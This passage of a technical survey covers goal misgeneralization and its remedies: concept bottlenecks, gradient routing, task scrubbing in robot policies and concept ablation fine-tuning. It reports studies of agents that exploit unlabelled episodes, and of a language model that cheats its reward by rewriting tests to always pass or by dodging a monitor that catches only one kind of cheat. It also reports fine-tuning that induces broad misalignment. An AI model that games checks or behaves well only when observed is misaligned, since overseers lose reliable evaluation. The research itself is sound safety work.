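A bottleneck limits the policy only if each concept carries nothing beyond what its name implies. When a concept carries more, the bottleneck leaks. In the two-feature example, suppose that the designer allows only the intended feature $c$ through and not the proxy $p$. If the concept model outputs

$$\hat c=c+0.1p,$$

its squared error is only 0.01, so it looks accurate. But $\hat c$ takes four different values (1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1), and a small network can recover both features from them. If the task loss also trains the concept model, and the proxy helps to predict the action, training can push the proxy into these small deviations. Rounding $\hat c$ to $+1$ or $-1$ would close this leak. SCoBots avoid it by training the object detector separately from the policy. In the experiments, nearly all the object data came straight from the game's memory.

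A designer can also leave a proxy in the list by accident. Suppose that someone deletes the distance between the two paddles in Pong but keeps both paddles' distances from the ball. If $y_a$, $y_e$ and $y_b$ are the vertical positions of the agent's paddle, the enemy's paddle and the ball, then

$$y_a-y_e=(y_a-y_b)+(y_b-y_e),$$

and the policy can calculate the deleted distance. Delfosse and colleagues found that neural networks can recompute missing relations in this way, which is why removing the enemy itself is safer than removing a relation.

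Some designs deliberately let extra information through the bottleneck. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier bottleneck agent with an optional layer that passes unnamed information to the part that chooses actions. This helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it also means the policy can use a proxy that nobody named. SCoBots leave this layer out.

### Object-centred agents in altered games

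*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. About 130 people played the originals and then an altered version, and their scores rose in 13 of 15 games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance of any agent, at 20%. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-centred agents, but all of them did much worse on most games where the gameplay had changed. So naming the objects was not enough to make the agents use them as a person would.

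How an agent receives an object's position also matters. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given screen coordinates with agents given each object's position relative to a chosen object, usually the player. The table shows average scores over five seeds in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, and in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road.

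| Agent's input | Network | Pong | Pong, enemy hidden | Freeway | Freeway, cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | Transformer | 18 | −20 | 31 | 8 |
| Screen coordinates | Simpler network | 18 | −19 | 31 | 0 |
| Relative positions | Transformer | 13 | 14 | 32 | 32 |
| Relative positions | Simpler network | 18 | 18 | 32 | 32 |
| Pixels | Convolutional | 17 | 17 | 32 | 32 |

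The agents with relative positions still received the enemy's position in training, yet they played just as well when the enemy was hidden. Relative positions can't be the whole explanation, because the SCoBot that followed the enemy also had access to distances between objects. It is also unclear why the pixel agent coped with the hidden enemy here but failed in the 2024 experiments. The two groups used different training lengths and settings, so whether an agent learns this shortcut seems to depend on training details that nobody chose with the shortcut in mind.

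Across ten altered games, the agents given relative positions lost 4% or 7% of their performance, depending on the network. The pixel agent also lost 7%, while the agents given screen coordinates lost 30% or 62%. When the whole picture shifted, the pixel agent lost 88%, but the agents given relative positions were almost unaffected because those positions don't change when everything moves together.

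This protection depends on choosing a suitable reference object. Derstroff and colleagues found that a transformer playing tag made 22.4 catches per episode when it received positions relative to the player, but only 0.7 when they were relative to a distractor.

### Sending two behaviours to separate modules

Gaze and bottlenecks both require the designer to pick out features of the input. Gradient routing instead uses labels for what the agent did. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let every part of the network contribute to the output, but choose which parts learn from each example. If $h$ is a vector of activations and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, the network uses

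$$\tilde h=m\odot h+(1-m)\odot\text{sg}(h),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and sg is a stop-gradient. The value of $\tilde h$ is the same as that of $h$, so the output doesn't change, but the gradient flows back only where the mask is one.

They tested this on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid with a diamond and a ghost at random squares, where the episode ended when the agent reached either one. The designer wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but often couldn't tell which one it had reached. At 10% oversight, each of the two squares had a 10% chance of being identified to the training algorithm as diamond or ghost. The agent could observe which squares would be identified, so it had the opportunity to behave well only when someone could check.

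The policy had a diamond module $M_D$, a ghost module $M_G$ and a gate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that mixed them:

$$h(s)=\gamma(s)\,M_D(s)+(1-\gamma(s))\,M_G(s).$$

Cloud and colleagues gave the same reward for both squares. When an episode ended at a labelled diamond, only the diamond module learned from it, and the gate learned to favour that module. Episodes that ended at a labelled ghost trained the ghost module in the same way. Unlabelled episodes updated everything as usual. After training, the researchers fixed $\gamma$ at 1, which removed the ghost module's influence.

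The resulting agent almost never headed for the ghost alone, even when neither square had a label. An agent trained with a penalty for labelled ghosts and a reward for every other arrival learned to exploit missing labels by going to the ghost whenever it was closer and unlabelled. Training only on labelled episodes did not produce the best behaviour when oversight was below 40%. Gradient routing with 5% oversight did about as well as these alternatives with 30%.

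At 10% oversight, they also compared gradient routing with an idealised method that could observe every outcome but trained on only a tenth of the episodes. That method took three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, but its final return was about 0.2 higher. The routed agent fell short because it walked onto the ghost when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Removing the module had stopped the agent from pursuing ghosts, but the agent had not learned to avoid them.

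This is direct evidence about goals, because the agent had two objects to choose between and the intervention changed which one it sought. The environment was tiny, though, and the result needed both the gate and the routing. With routing alone, the modules specialised early in training and then, on average, lost that specialisation.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that a few labels are enough because of an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled episodes builds ghost-seeking computation in the ghost module. That module also runs during unlabelled episodes, where it already produces much of the ghost-seeking behaviour, so training does less to build the same computation in the rest of the network.

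*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models trained with a faulty reward. Qwen3-8B had to return a solution to an arithmetic puzzle and code to test it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing a rule from the test, or solving an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

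Penalising detected cheating eliminated that kind of cheating, but the model then cheated in another way, removing a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues left the reward unchanged and let flagged attempts update only a removable set of extra neurons. They also trained the model on separate programming problems with those neurons switched off, so that it would still work without them. Before the neurons were removed, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

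The undetected kinds of cheating never became common during this training, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra neurons absorbed them. Since the method didn't penalise the detectable cheat, training put little pressure on the model to develop another. In smaller experiments with several kinds of cheating, flagging some of them suppressed the others too.

### When the designer's list is incomplete

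| Method | What the designer supplies | If the list omits a feature the agent needs | If the designer overlooks a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Eye-tracking recordings of experts | The encoder is less active there but can keep some of the information | It can survive, especially near something the expert looks at |
| Concept bottleneck | Named concepts and a way to extract them | The policy can't use it unless it leaks through | The policy can rely on it fully |
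| Gradient routing | Labels for some behaviour and a module to remove | The policy can still learn it from the full input | It remains unless the removed module absorbed it |

In two Atari games, GABRIL still performed reasonably well when only 20% of the data included gaze recordings. The expert's gaze determines which features count as important, so the designer doesn't have to name them but has little control over which ones are chosen.

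A bottleneck, by contrast, gives the designer precise control but fails abruptly when a feature the agent needs is missing. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their object lists don't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. When Derstroff and colleagues changed the maze, the score of their transformer with relative positions fell from 2,449 to 214. Its lack of information about the walls may have contributed, but the pixel agent could see the walls and its score still fell from 3,907 to 466.

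Gradient routing depends less on the choice of features, but it requires behaviours that can be separated. Its designers warn that two behaviours may share the same skills, so that removing one damages the other. Even if the modules separate cleanly, the remaining one has to act in situations the removed one used to handle, and it may not have learned to do so well.

None of these methods would be enough for the original CoinRun levels. Even if a bottleneck passed on only the obstacles and the coin's position relative to the agent, "move towards the coin" and "move right" would still earn the same reward, and moving right doesn't require the coin's position. Always moving right even satisfies the gaze proof's definition of robustness, since a policy that always takes the same action doesn't depend on any confounder. Gradient routing couldn't separate the two goals either, because every episode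 that ends at the coin also ends at the right-hand end of the level.

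## Making the proxy harder to use

In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level appear in the same image. Many robots instead receive the intended goal separately, as a written instruction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. Most VLAs start from a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of text and images, and add a network called an action expert that turns that model's representation into movements. Designers then train the whole policy to imitate recorded demonstrations.

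The recordings often pair each scene with one task. If a certain arrangement of groceries always came with the request for tomato sauce, the policy can reach for the tomato sauce whenever it sees that arrangement, regardless of the instruction. A policy that does this has learned a visual shortcut, using the scene as a proxy for the instruction.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies by keeping the scene fixed and requesting a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the object named in the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, behaved similarly on a real robot. They usually picked up the wrong object and delivered it successfully, so the errors came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from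 a lack of skill.

The instruction still had some effect. Replacing it with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on one set of familiar tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. A probe could recover the requested object almost perfectly from the representation of the instruction, but that information was mostly unused. The probe's accuracy isn't surprising, because the instruction names the object.

### What it costs to ignore the instruction

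Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, explain why imitation permits this shortcut. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated action. The conditional entropy $H(a\mid v)$ measures how uncertain the action remains once the image is known. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action, the best possible loss is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(a\mid v)$ for one that uses only the image. The difference is

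$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\leq H(\ell\mid v).$$

Ignoring the instruction can therefore raise the loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a scene is equally likely to come with either of two instructions, that limit is 1 bit. If the scene predicts the instruction 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.08 bits, and if the scene always predicts the instruction, it is zero. The loss may therefore barely penalise the vision-only policy, although the bound doesn't show that training will find it.

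*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies without any instructions. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the vision-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The paper also used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks. On the three sets where each scene had one task, the vision-only policy succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth set, called Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and the vision-only policy succeeded 9.8% of the time, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten at random. The policy with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time on Goal.

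### Task scrubbing

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method called task scrubbing. The method trains the visual part of the policy to make the task harder to identify, so that the policy has to rely more on the instruction.

1. The vision encoder turns the camera images into visual tokens $v_1,\ldots,v_N$, which are vectors representing parts of the images.
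2. Before these tokens mix with the instruction, the method averages them into $\bar v=\frac1N\sum_i v_i$.
3. A small classifier tries to predict from $\bar v$ which task the demonstration shows.
4. The classifier's error produces a gradient. A gradient-reversal layer leaves $\bar v$ unchanged on the way forward but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder.

The objective looks like that of an ordinary auxiliary loss,

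$$L=L_{\text{action}}+w\,L_{\text{task}},$$

but if $\phi$ denotes the parameters of the visual pathway and $\omega$ those of the classifier, the updates use

$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{action}}-w\nabla_\phi L_{\text{task}}\quad\text{and}\quad w\nabla_\omega L_{\text{task}}.$$

As the classifier learns to identify the task, the visual pathway is trained to make that identification fail. The action loss still trains the visual pathway to keep information needed to control the arm, such as the position of a bowl. SmolVLA, a small VLA, normally keeps its vision encoder frozen, so Gerigk and colleagues added a trainable adapter to the model that initially has no effect.

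Auxiliary losses on fully confounded data usually can't separate the intended goal from the proxy, and the task label has the same weakness. If each task always has its own camera angle, the label matches the camera angle just as closely as it matches the instruction. Task scrubbing can still work because the designer attaches the classifier to the visual tokens, which builds in the assumption that the policy should use the instruction, not the image, to determine which task to do. The same approach isn't possible in CoinRun, where the agent has to find both the coin and the wall in the image.

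### Measuring what steers the arm

The main experiment used two LIBERO tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places. In training, each task had its own camera angle. The test paired each instruction with the other task's angle. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these crossed episodes in which the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong bowl location.

Gerigk and colleagues also developed two measures that don't require running the robot. Both use $h$, the average final-layer activation of the tokens that produce the action, at the start of an episode. The first measure, action margin, compares $h$ in a crossed case $x$ with its average in the two ordinary cases. One of these, $c_{\text{task}}$, shares the instruction with the crossed case, and the other, $c_{\text{cue}}$, shares the camera angle:

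$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

The margin is 1 if the activations exactly match the case with the same camera angle and −1 if they match the case with the same instruction. Ranking 21 combinations of models and camera differences by action margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (a Kendall correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order).

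The second measure, language share, uses the direction in activation space that separates the two ordinary cases. Let $S_L$ be how far the activations move along this direction when the instruction changes and the image doesn't, and let $S_V$ be how far they move when the camera angle changes and the instruction doesn't. Then

$$\text{language share}=\frac{|S_L|}{|S_L|+|S_V|}.$$

If changing the instruction moves the activations by 1 and changing the camera angle moves them by 3, the language share is 0.25.

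Gerigk and colleagues blocked attention from the action tokens to each kind of input, one layer at a time, to see where the shortcut enters. Visual information pushed the activations towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed them back in later layers, but in models prone to the shortcut it did so only weakly or even pushed them further towards the shortcut. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with another one could make it much more prone to the shortcut, even with the same demonstrations, so whether a policy learns a shortcut that the data allows also depends on the model.

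### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The table shows results for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three seeds. Each cell gives the percentage before and after adding task scrubbing.

| Model | Success, crossed cases | Shortcut rate | Success, ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
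| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The result for π0 is the clearest evidence that task scrubbing can change which goal a policy pursues. Before scrubbing, π0 almost always went to the bowl that matched the camera angle. Afterwards it never did, and it completed the requested task in nearly half the crossed episodes. Its success rate on ordinary episodes barely fell. In the remaining crossed episodes it failed without taking the shortcut, so a shortcut rate of zero doesn't mean the policy reliably follows instructions.

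Both columns are needed to interpret SmolVLA's results. The model failed 90% of crossed episodes before scrubbing but never took the shortcut, so its improvement to 73% means it became more skilled at working from an unfamiliar camera angle, not that its goal changed. The method was least reliable for π0.5, where one of three seeds kept the shortcut and average success on ordinary cases fell from 66% to 45%.

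In a second simulator, the robot had to put a block on the left or right mat, and the background colour matched the instruction during training. Scrubbing removed π0's shortcut and raised its success on crossed cases from 0% to 62%, but its success on ordinary cases fell from 94% to 85%. For π0.5, success on crossed cases rose from 0% to 39%, but the shortcut rate was still 39% and success on ordinary cases fell from 97% to 57%.

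On a real robot, the policy had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, purple cups always went left and green cups went right. With cup colour as the only cue, the policies took few shortcuts even without scrubbing. Gerigk and colleagues then added a blue towel to the background of the purple-cup demonstrations. Scrubbing raised success on crossed cases from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA, and from 0% to 100% for the version with an older vision-language model. That second version took the shortcut in every crossed trial without scrubbing, and neither version took it with scrubbing. Each condition had only one training run, but a change from 0% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

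The weight $w$ needs careful tuning. In simulation, Gerigk and colleagues chose it separately for each model and simulator, using one seed and favouring values that gave high success on crossed cases, which amounts to tuning on the test distribution. The chosen weights ranged from 0.175 to 12, so a designer would have little idea what value to use without crossed cases, and might be able to train on similar cases directly if they were available. The real-robot experiments are more convincing in this respect because they reused the LIBERO weights without further tuning.

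### The cue is still in the representation

Task scrubbing did not remove task information from the visual representation. During training, the classifier and a second classifier that had no effect on the policy both fell to chance accuracy or below. But linear probes trained after policy training ended still consistently identified the task from the visual tokens.

Gerigk and colleagues suggest that this happens because the visual pathway keeps changing how it encodes the task. The classifier and the action expert both have to keep relearning the encoding, while the instruction identifies the task the same way throughout, so the policy comes to rely on the instruction. Language share also rose sharply during training with scrubbing, and without it rose too little or fell. This fits their explanation, but a more direct test would be to switch off the scrubbing loss and keep training on the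 same demonstrations. If the instability protects the policy, the shortcut might return once the encoding settles.

They also tried a more direct way to make the policy rely on language, which was to penalise the action tokens for attending to the image:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\text{mean}(A_{\text{action}\to\text{image}}),\qquad \lambda=1.$$

Here $A_{\text{action}\to\text{image}}$ holds the attention weights from action tokens to image tokens. The penalty raised language share above 90% in every model tested. It worked fairly well for SmolVLA, which succeeded in 67% of crossed cases, compared with 73% for scrubbing. But π0 still took the shortcut 68% of the time and succeeded in 3% of crossed cases. π0.5 took the shortcut 79% of the time and never succeeded.

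The comparison somewhat favours scrubbing, because its weight was tuned for each model, while the penalty's weight was the same for all of them. Gerigk and colleagues suggest using language share to adjust $w$ during training. But π0 and π0.5 mostly followed the camera angle even with a language share above 90%, so a high language share can't replace a behavioural test.

### Other ways to strengthen the instruction

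LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, rewards a policy for choosing actions that reveal what the instruction was. It adds 64 tokens called action queries and passes only these to the action expert. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the same model can act as a vision-only policy when the queries come before the instruction and as a full policy when they come after it. The method aims to increase

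$$\log\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)},$$

which is high when the instruction is easier to guess from the action and the image together than from the image alone. By Bayes' rule, the same ratio compares how probable the action is under the full policy and under the vision-only one.

The average of this quantity over the training data is the same difference in entropies as before, so it too is at most $H(\ell\mid v)$. If the image always determines the instruction, this bound is zero and there is nothing to gain. LangForce's actual loss departs from this idea by applying a stop-gradient to the denominator and replacing the numerator with a measure of how well the model predicts the instruction from the image and the vision-only queries. Its gradient therefore trains the model to infer the instruction from the image, which is close to the opposite of task scrubbing.

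LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in a simulator that looked different from the training videos, though the action queries accounted for only 2.3 points of that gain. On a real robot that had to pick up one of four vegetables, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. The extra loss may help by preserving the vision-language model's existing language ability, since the model could still solve a maths problem in words after training, while the baseline produced gibberish. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that LangForce and the other models it tested all struggled with instructions about how to perform a task, such as corrections to a movement.

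Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, change the order of training instead. They first train the action expert on images and actions, with no instructions and with the vision-language model frozen. They then add the instructions and train everything together. The group's earlier analysis suggests this could help because, once the policy has learned everything it can from images, it can reduce the loss further only by using the instruction. But the possible reduction is again at most $H(\ell\mid v)$, so this argument also requires some scenes with more than one instruction. Task scrubbing doesn't have this limit, because it makes the visual route less dependable instead of relying on the action loss to make the policy use language.

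On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, action-expert pretraining succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, compared with 16 for π0.5. Xu and colleagues also used LIBERO-PRO, which changes the requested object in one test and swaps the positions of objects in another. Their best version averaged 27% over both tests, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. The LIBERO-PRO scores for π0.5 may be unreliable, because Xu and colleagues report 0% or 1% success when the requested object changed, but Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, got 11% to 53% after correcting how the benchmark delivers instructions to the policy.

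A designer can also give the policy something else to predict. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, kept the number of training samples fixed but used half of them to predict either encoded future images or a compressed description of how the scene would change. Predicting future images raised average success on LIBERO from 96.5% to as much as 98.15% and also helped on four real-robot tasks. The main experiments didn't put the instruction and the scene in conflict, so these scores measure only skill. Two of the policies Jiang and colleagues tested had also learned to predict future video, and they went for the original object in over 96% of trials. Shen and colleagues' encodings of future images also grouped examples by task, so predicting them could even make it easier to infer the task from the scene.

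### When the instruction becomes the proxy

A policy can follow the instruction and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the tomato sauce was always in the same place in the demonstrations that requested it. The policy could learn to move there whenever it receives the words "tomato sauce", without looking for the bottle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this an instruction shortcut in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

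Researchers tested six VLAs in November 2026 by moving the requested object and, separately, by requesting a different object in the same scene. When the request changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went where the scene's original task had taken them. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 instead went to where the newly requested object had been in training. SmolVLA had resisted the camera-angle shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, so resistance to one visual cue doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

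π0.5 can partly locate a moved object. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the model's attention from the object's name followed it to its new position, but the arm mostly went to the old one. To find out why, they cut two routes by which the instruction reaches the action. One route passes through the image tokens, which combine the object's name with what the camera shows. The other goes directly from the instruction to the action tokens. Out of 200 episodes with a moved object, the unmodified policy reached the object in 29. Cutting the route through the image reduced this to 0, and cutting the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, the policy without the direct route still reached them in 199 of 200 episodes.

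These results suggest that the direct route carries the instruction shortcut, so strengthening the whole instruction could strengthen the shortcut too. A method called CAG strengthens the instruction while the robot is in use, by exaggerating the difference between the policy's predictions with and without it. When the alphabet soup had been moved, CAG reduced successful reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most trials, the gripper instead closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup used to be.

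Zhang and colleagues propose strengthening only the route through the image and suppressing the direct one. If $v$ now stands for the movement that the policy predicts, $v_g$ for the contribution of the route through the image and $v_d$ for that of the direct route, their method uses

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d.$$

It doesn't retrain the policy. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the requested object, averaged over three sets of tasks.

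| Policy | Object moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.6% | 44.6% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 61.1% | 47.7% |
| π0.5 with separate routes adjusted | 76.5% | 50.4% |
| Action-expert pretraining | 54.9% | 50.1% |
| RSS | 78.7% | 58.8% |

CAG and action-expert pretraining did better than π0.5 when the request changed and worse when the object moved. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for LangForce and suggest that it relies too heavily on language. RSS also strengthens the instruction's effect relative to a prediction made without it, but it did better than π0.5 on both tests. So pushing a policy towards language can create a new proxy, but doesn't have to. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because RSS, LangForce and action-expert pretraining also differ from π0.5 in ways unrelated to how they treat the instruction.

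Another proposal, *LA4VLA* (2026), is to pretrain policies on instructions and actions with no images. This could strengthen the link between words and movements, but without images a policy can't learn that the same words require a different movement when the object is somewhere else.

Chen and colleagues trace the instruction shortcut to the demonstrations. In much of LIBERO, either the scene or the instruction is enough to identify the task, and each task involves only a narrow range of movements, so a policy can choose a familiar movement using just one of the two inputs. In 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions, π0.5 repeated a familiar movement 69% of the time. In nine of these trials, the researchers swapped the requested object with another object, then shifted that other object from the requested object's old position. The arm followed the shifted object every time, so the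 policy was using the camera to guide its grasp but not to choose what to grasp.

Their remedy is to add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. On LIBERO-PRO, this raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% with changed requests. On a real robot, spreading 400 demonstrations over four layouts instead of one raised success at new positions from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40. The new scenes also have to look different enough. Mirroring one set of scenes from front to back changed the required movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

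The published tests of task scrubbing can't rule out an instruction shortcut. They changed the camera angle, the background or the colour of the cup, but each instruction still referred to the same place as in training. A policy that had memorised one movement for "left" and another for "right" would pass, and its language share would be high. A stricter test would give the policy the other task's camera angle and move the bowl that the instruction names. A policy with the visual shortcut would go to the wrong bowl, one with the instruction shortcut would go to the named bowl's old position, and one that had learned the intended goal would go to the named bowl's new position.

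## Constraining concepts while fine-tuning language models

Task scrubbing weakens a proxy without locating it inside the network. In language models, researchers can often locate an unwanted concept and then limit how training uses it. They have mostly tried this on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

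*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

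Emergent misalignment is real but varies with the model and the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

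### How it resembles goal misgeneralization

In both cases, the training data fit more than one way of behaving. The insecure code examples fit both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user whenever possible", much as the CoinRun levels fit both "get the coin" and "move right". *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that the broad change of character is the easier solution for the model, which resembles networks' tendency to rely on the more available feature.

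But the CoinRun designer wanted the coin and rewarded it correctly, whereas these researchers train the bad behaviour deliberately and count it as a success if that behaviour stays narrow. A general wish to cause harm is also a broader disposition that would include writing insecure code, rather than a proxy for it. The usual evidence is answers to single questions, which don't show that the model would work towards a harmful outcome.

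Some cases are closer to goal misgeneralization because the narrow behaviour is itself an unintended way of earning reward. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites reinforcement learning experiments in which models learned to cheat for reward and then became broadly misaligned. A training prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%.

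### From a concept to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token, at each layer, as a vector of activations $h$, which has 5,120 numbers in the model Nadaf studied. A direction $v$ corresponds to a concept if moving $h$ along $v$ makes the model behave as though the concept were more present. When $v$ has length 1, the dot product $h\cdot v$ measures how much of the concept $h$ contains.

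One way to find such a direction is to compare two situations that differ only in the concept. Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions for each of four subject areas. The overlap between areas averaged 0.513, whereas random sets of four directions would score 0.0008. The model therefore had a fairly general representation of a reckless character before being fine-tuned on bad advice.

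Another way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds $h$ from a long list of features of which only a few are active at once:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k .$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_k$ and a strength $z_k$ that depends on the text, while $b$ is a constant. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to change the assistant's character. It steered the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other feature. The steering test matters because the texts alone, like probes, don't show that the model uses the feature.

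### Removing a concept during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and collect candidate directions. These are either the main directions in which its activations moved or features from a sparse autoencoder.
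2. Read the texts that score highest and lowest on each candidate, and pick out the directions that represent unwanted concepts. The texts come from the training data or from answers to generic chat prompts, so this step doesn't require examples of the bad generalization.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, replacing each activation vector with
$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v .$$
4. Stop replacing the activations and use the model normally.

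The two-feature example shows why this can work even when training is fully confounded. The readout received $(c,3p)$ and learned to follow the proxy $p$. If we project out the proxy's direction, $v=(0,1)$, the readout receives $(c,0)$, so training changes only the weight on $c$. When we stop projecting, $p$ reaches the readout again, but its weight is still zero. The designer supplies the information missing from the data by choosing which feature to remove.

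The direction has to be fairly accurate. Suppose it is off by an angle $\theta$, so that the projection removes some of $c$ and leaves some of $p$. After training, the score in cases where the two features disagree is

$$f=k(\cos^2\theta-9\sin^2\theta)\,c$$

for some positive $k$. The agent follows the intended feature only if $\theta$ is below about 18 degrees. Beyond that, it follows the proxy again, although its training behaviour looks the same.

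### Three tests of CAFT

kh4dien and colleagues first trained two models on insecure code. Some of the directions they removed responded to text about violence, illegal activities or secrets. Misaligned answers became about ten times rarer overall (18 times for a Qwen model and 6 times for a Mistral model), and the models still wrote insecure code. Simply training on fewer examples left the models much more misaligned for the same amount of insecure code. Removing random directions, or the highest-ranked directions without interpreting them, also worked less well, so the researchers' judgement about meaning contributed something.

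The other two tasks are closer to CoinRun because a misleading cue was present in all of the training data and reversed at test. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, which matched stereotypes about professions in training and contradicted them at test. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model usually learned the wrong rule. CAFT raised accuracy on the reversed cases from near 0% to near 100% in some settings.

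CAFT didn't always work on the paired questions. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports success in 10 of 16 scenarios. In one hard case, which paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns, kh4dien and colleagues had trouble finding features that belonged to only one of these concepts. This kind of inaccuracy makes the method fail in the two-feature example. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that a model could use an unwanted concept through directions they had missed, or could learn some other unwanted rule. If a designer can add examples of good behaviour to the training data, they expect this to work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment.

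### What else the projection removes

Nadaf applied the same kind of projection to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on harmful advice. The projection cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the result with insecure code. A model can write insecure code without representing a reckless character, but giving reckless advice may be part of that representation's function. Nadaf also used the same alignment judge to measure the narrow and broad behaviour, so anything that made the model better behaved in general would have lowered both scores.

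The projection has to act on the activations. When Nadaf instead blocked certain weights from being updated along the same directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact. Timing also mattered, since projecting out the directions only after training, while the model generated its answers, removed about a third of the misalignment.

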